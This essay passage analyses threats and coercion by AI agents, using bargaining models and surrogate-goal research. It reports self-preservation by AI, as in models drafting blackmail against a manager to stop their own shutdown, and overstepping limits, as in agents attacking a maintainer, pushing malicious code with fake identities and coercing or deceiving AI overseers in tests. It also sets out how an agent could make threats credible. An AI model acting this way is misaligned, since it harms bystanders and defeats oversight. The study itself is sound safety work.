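Armed groups need recruits, money and shelter, and can lose them when their attacks disgust supporters. An AI agent needs computing power and network access, which it might be able to buy or steal. It would then have one less reason to spare civilians. But its independence could also make concessions less effective. In Coe and colleagues' model, supporters who are satisfied by concessions restrain a group by withdrawing their help, and an independent agent would have no such supporters.

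### Verifiable promises and greater harm

Suppose a demand is costly to meet, with v = 50, and δ is 0.9. The right-hand side of the attrition inequality, v < qc/(1−δ), then takes these values:

| | Limited harm (c = 1) | Greater harm (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful promise (q = 0.2) | 2 | 20 |
| Verified promise (q = 1) | 10 | 100 |

In this example, the target gives in only if the agent can both do the greater harm and prove that it would stop. Proof multiplies the pressure by five at most, because q can't exceed 1. The harm has no such limit, so even if q were only 0.01, the target would do better to concede once c exceeded 500.

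An AI agent might show that it will keep its promises by letting others inspect its code. Clifton describes a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about programs that read each other's code before playing a game in which each would normally betray the other. If each program cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own, neither side gains by submitting a different program. No armed group can open its leaders' intentions to inspection like this. However, Clifton expects advanced AI systems to lack easily identifiable goals. He also points out that a machine's physical actions might not match its code.

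The attrition inequality assumes that the target is already suffering attacks, which will continue if it refuses. An AI agent might instead threaten a single enormous harm that it has never committed before. Let H be the size of that harm, s the chance that it follows a refusal and r the chance that it follows a concession. In this simple illustration, conceding is worthwhile if

v < (s − r)H.

Suppose the threatened harm, H, is 1,000 and the value of what the target would give up, v, is 50. Conceding is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm after a refusal, s, exceeds the probability of harm after a concession, r, by more than 0.05. If the two probabilities are equal, no threat is large enough. An agent could raise s by harming some bystanders to demonstrate its destructive power, but this might also raise r, because the target could conclude that the agent will hurt people whatever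 it receives. The problem that Abrahms sees in terrorism could therefore persist at a much larger scale.

### Committing to a threat or to a refusal

In Clifton's example, the threatener gains 5 if the target gives in, but loses 2 if the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if it suffers the harm. The target can ignore the threat if carrying it out would only leave the threatener worse off, just as a government can when an armed group threatens a single attack.

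An agent that could bind itself in advance, perhaps by changing its own code, would not have this problem. With these payoffs, a binding threat is worth making if the chance that the target gives in is above 2/7, or about 29 percent.

Targets could also use binding commitments to defend themselves. Developers might build an AI agent that, unlike a human government, couldn't break a pledge to refuse demands. A threatener who knew this would have little reason to make the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* likens this defence to refusing to negotiate with terrorists, but the same kinds of commitment can also make threats credible.

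The result may be a race to commit first. Clifton compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. If both do it at once, they crash. Similarly, if a threatener commits to carrying out its threat and a target commits to refusing, each before learning what the other has done, the threatener carries out the threat and the bystanders suffer. Transparency may not prevent this, because it lets each side see whether the other has already committed but also gives both more reason to commit early.

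Clifton outlines a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other side rejects a particular division of the prize. This avoids the harm if both agents calculate a fair division the same way, but it can fail if their methods or estimates differ.

### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. They are meant to make threats harmless even when they are carried out. The person who deploys an AI agent gives it an extra goal that she doesn't care about, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. The agent then takes a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on hurting someone. A threatener can therefore threaten to burn money instead, and if the agent refuses, the threatener burns the money without hurting anyone.

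In Clifton's version, the harmless threat is slightly cheaper to carry out, costing the threatener 1.9 instead of 2, so that the threatener has a reason to prefer it. If the agent gives in to 60 percent of threats of either kind, his payoffs give these averages for each threat:

| | Threat against the real goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 2.2 | 2.24 |
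| Loss to the person the agent represents | 7 | 3 |

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents behave that leaves nobody worse off. If the target's real goal is to protect bystanders, the bystanders benefit too, because they are no longer hurt when the target refuses a threat. The threatener also loses nothing, though it would if the target committed to refusing every threat.

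But surrogate goals don't discourage coercion. The agent still gives in 60 percent of the time, and because the threat takes fewer resources, it is worth making at a success rate of about 28 percent instead of 29, so threats might become slightly more common.

The proposal has several other difficulties. The threatener has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. An agent might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, and a third to protect the second. Since each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last, the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with only one. A threatener who wants to hurt people out of hatred has no reason to burn money instead. A human government could hardly convince anyone that it fears burning money as much as the deaths of its citizens, so the idea is better suited to AI targets.

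Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build such a goal into language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether the models reacted to both the same way. They compared written instructions, fine-tuning (extra training on examples) and two versions of a three-step procedure.

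In the three-step procedure, the model first checks whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the new version in a fresh context. Separating the steps matters because the model might give in less often if its context showed that no real harm would follow.

Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure were about equally good at matching the two kinds of response, and both were far better than instructions alone. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on other tasks. These results are evidence that developers can produce the intended behaviour in written scenarios where the agent can only give in or refuse. Whether a real threatener would trust the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat is still a matter of argument.

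### Blackmail and pressure by AI agents

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how models behaved as email agents with access to a company's private data. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a scenario in which a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

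Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a deliberately extreme scenario, the models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

These rates don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic tested 16 models and, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that models from every developer had at least sometimes done harmful things when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or achieve their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's statement that it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

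Anthropic (2026) describes a real case that has since occurred. An agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

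AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible by permitted means, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI found no evidence that the misbehavior caused real-world harm, and can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

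These cases are evidence that some models use blackmail or pressure without being told to, but none of them resembles a campaign against bystanders. In the blackmail test and the matplotlib case, the agent tried to hurt the person making the decision. In AISI's case, the malicious code could have harmed other people, but the agent tried to hide that danger instead of using it as a threat. The demands were also small, since a refusal to approve a piece of code is much easier to reverse than a refusal to give up a province.

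### Threats from one AI agent to another

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing threats against bystanders. In three simulated settings, an AI agent asked an AI overseer to approve something that broke the rules, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or increase the risk of financial and reputational harm to a named person in the scenario.

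| Method | Rise in approvals across all runs | Rise in runs where the agent used the method as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31 points | 36 points |
| Persuasion | 19 points | 18 points |
| Coercion | 6 points | 15 points |

The two figures for coercion differ largely because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to coerce in 95 percent of its runs. The 15-point estimate may also be too high. An alternative estimate using all the runs puts the effect of attempting coercion at about 6 to 10 points.

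Even this smaller effect may not come from the threats. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these settings, yet it won approval in 18 percent of its coercion runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and won approval in 13 and 12 percent. The agents also made false claims in 42 percent of the coercion runs, and they could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision.

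No overseer gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments accompanying the threats may have persuaded the overseers. They also suggest that the arguments may have let overseers back down without appearing to, a possibility familiar from conflicts between states.

When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80 percent of the time and said 77 percent of the time that it had not affected their decision. They did so even when refusing put the named person at risk. In these runs, the overseers followed something like a no-concessions policy more consistently than many governments have.

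Models differed greatly in how often they threatened bystanders. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so in nearly every run, and in 64 to 91 percent of runs they used a tool that endangered the named person. The models had been instructed to coerce, so these results are evidence only of what they will do when told to.

Coercion gained more when two agents negotiated as equals over the time of a meeting. The coercing agent got its preferred time in 54 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent when it negotiated fairly. But 45 percent of the negotiations ended without a meeting, so its average result hardly improved. Agents told to persuade also held out for their preferred time and often got nothing, so stubbornness may explain much of this pattern.

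The experiment is therefore some evidence that current models can resist a threat to a bystander, at least when they have written rules to apply and the decision is routine. But the models may have recognised that they were being tested and that nobody would really suffer. A further experiment could vary the size of the threatened harm and whether the overseer can verify the promise that a concession would prevent it. If the reasoning behind the attrition inequality applies to AI agents, overseers would give in most often when the harm is large and the promise is verifiable.
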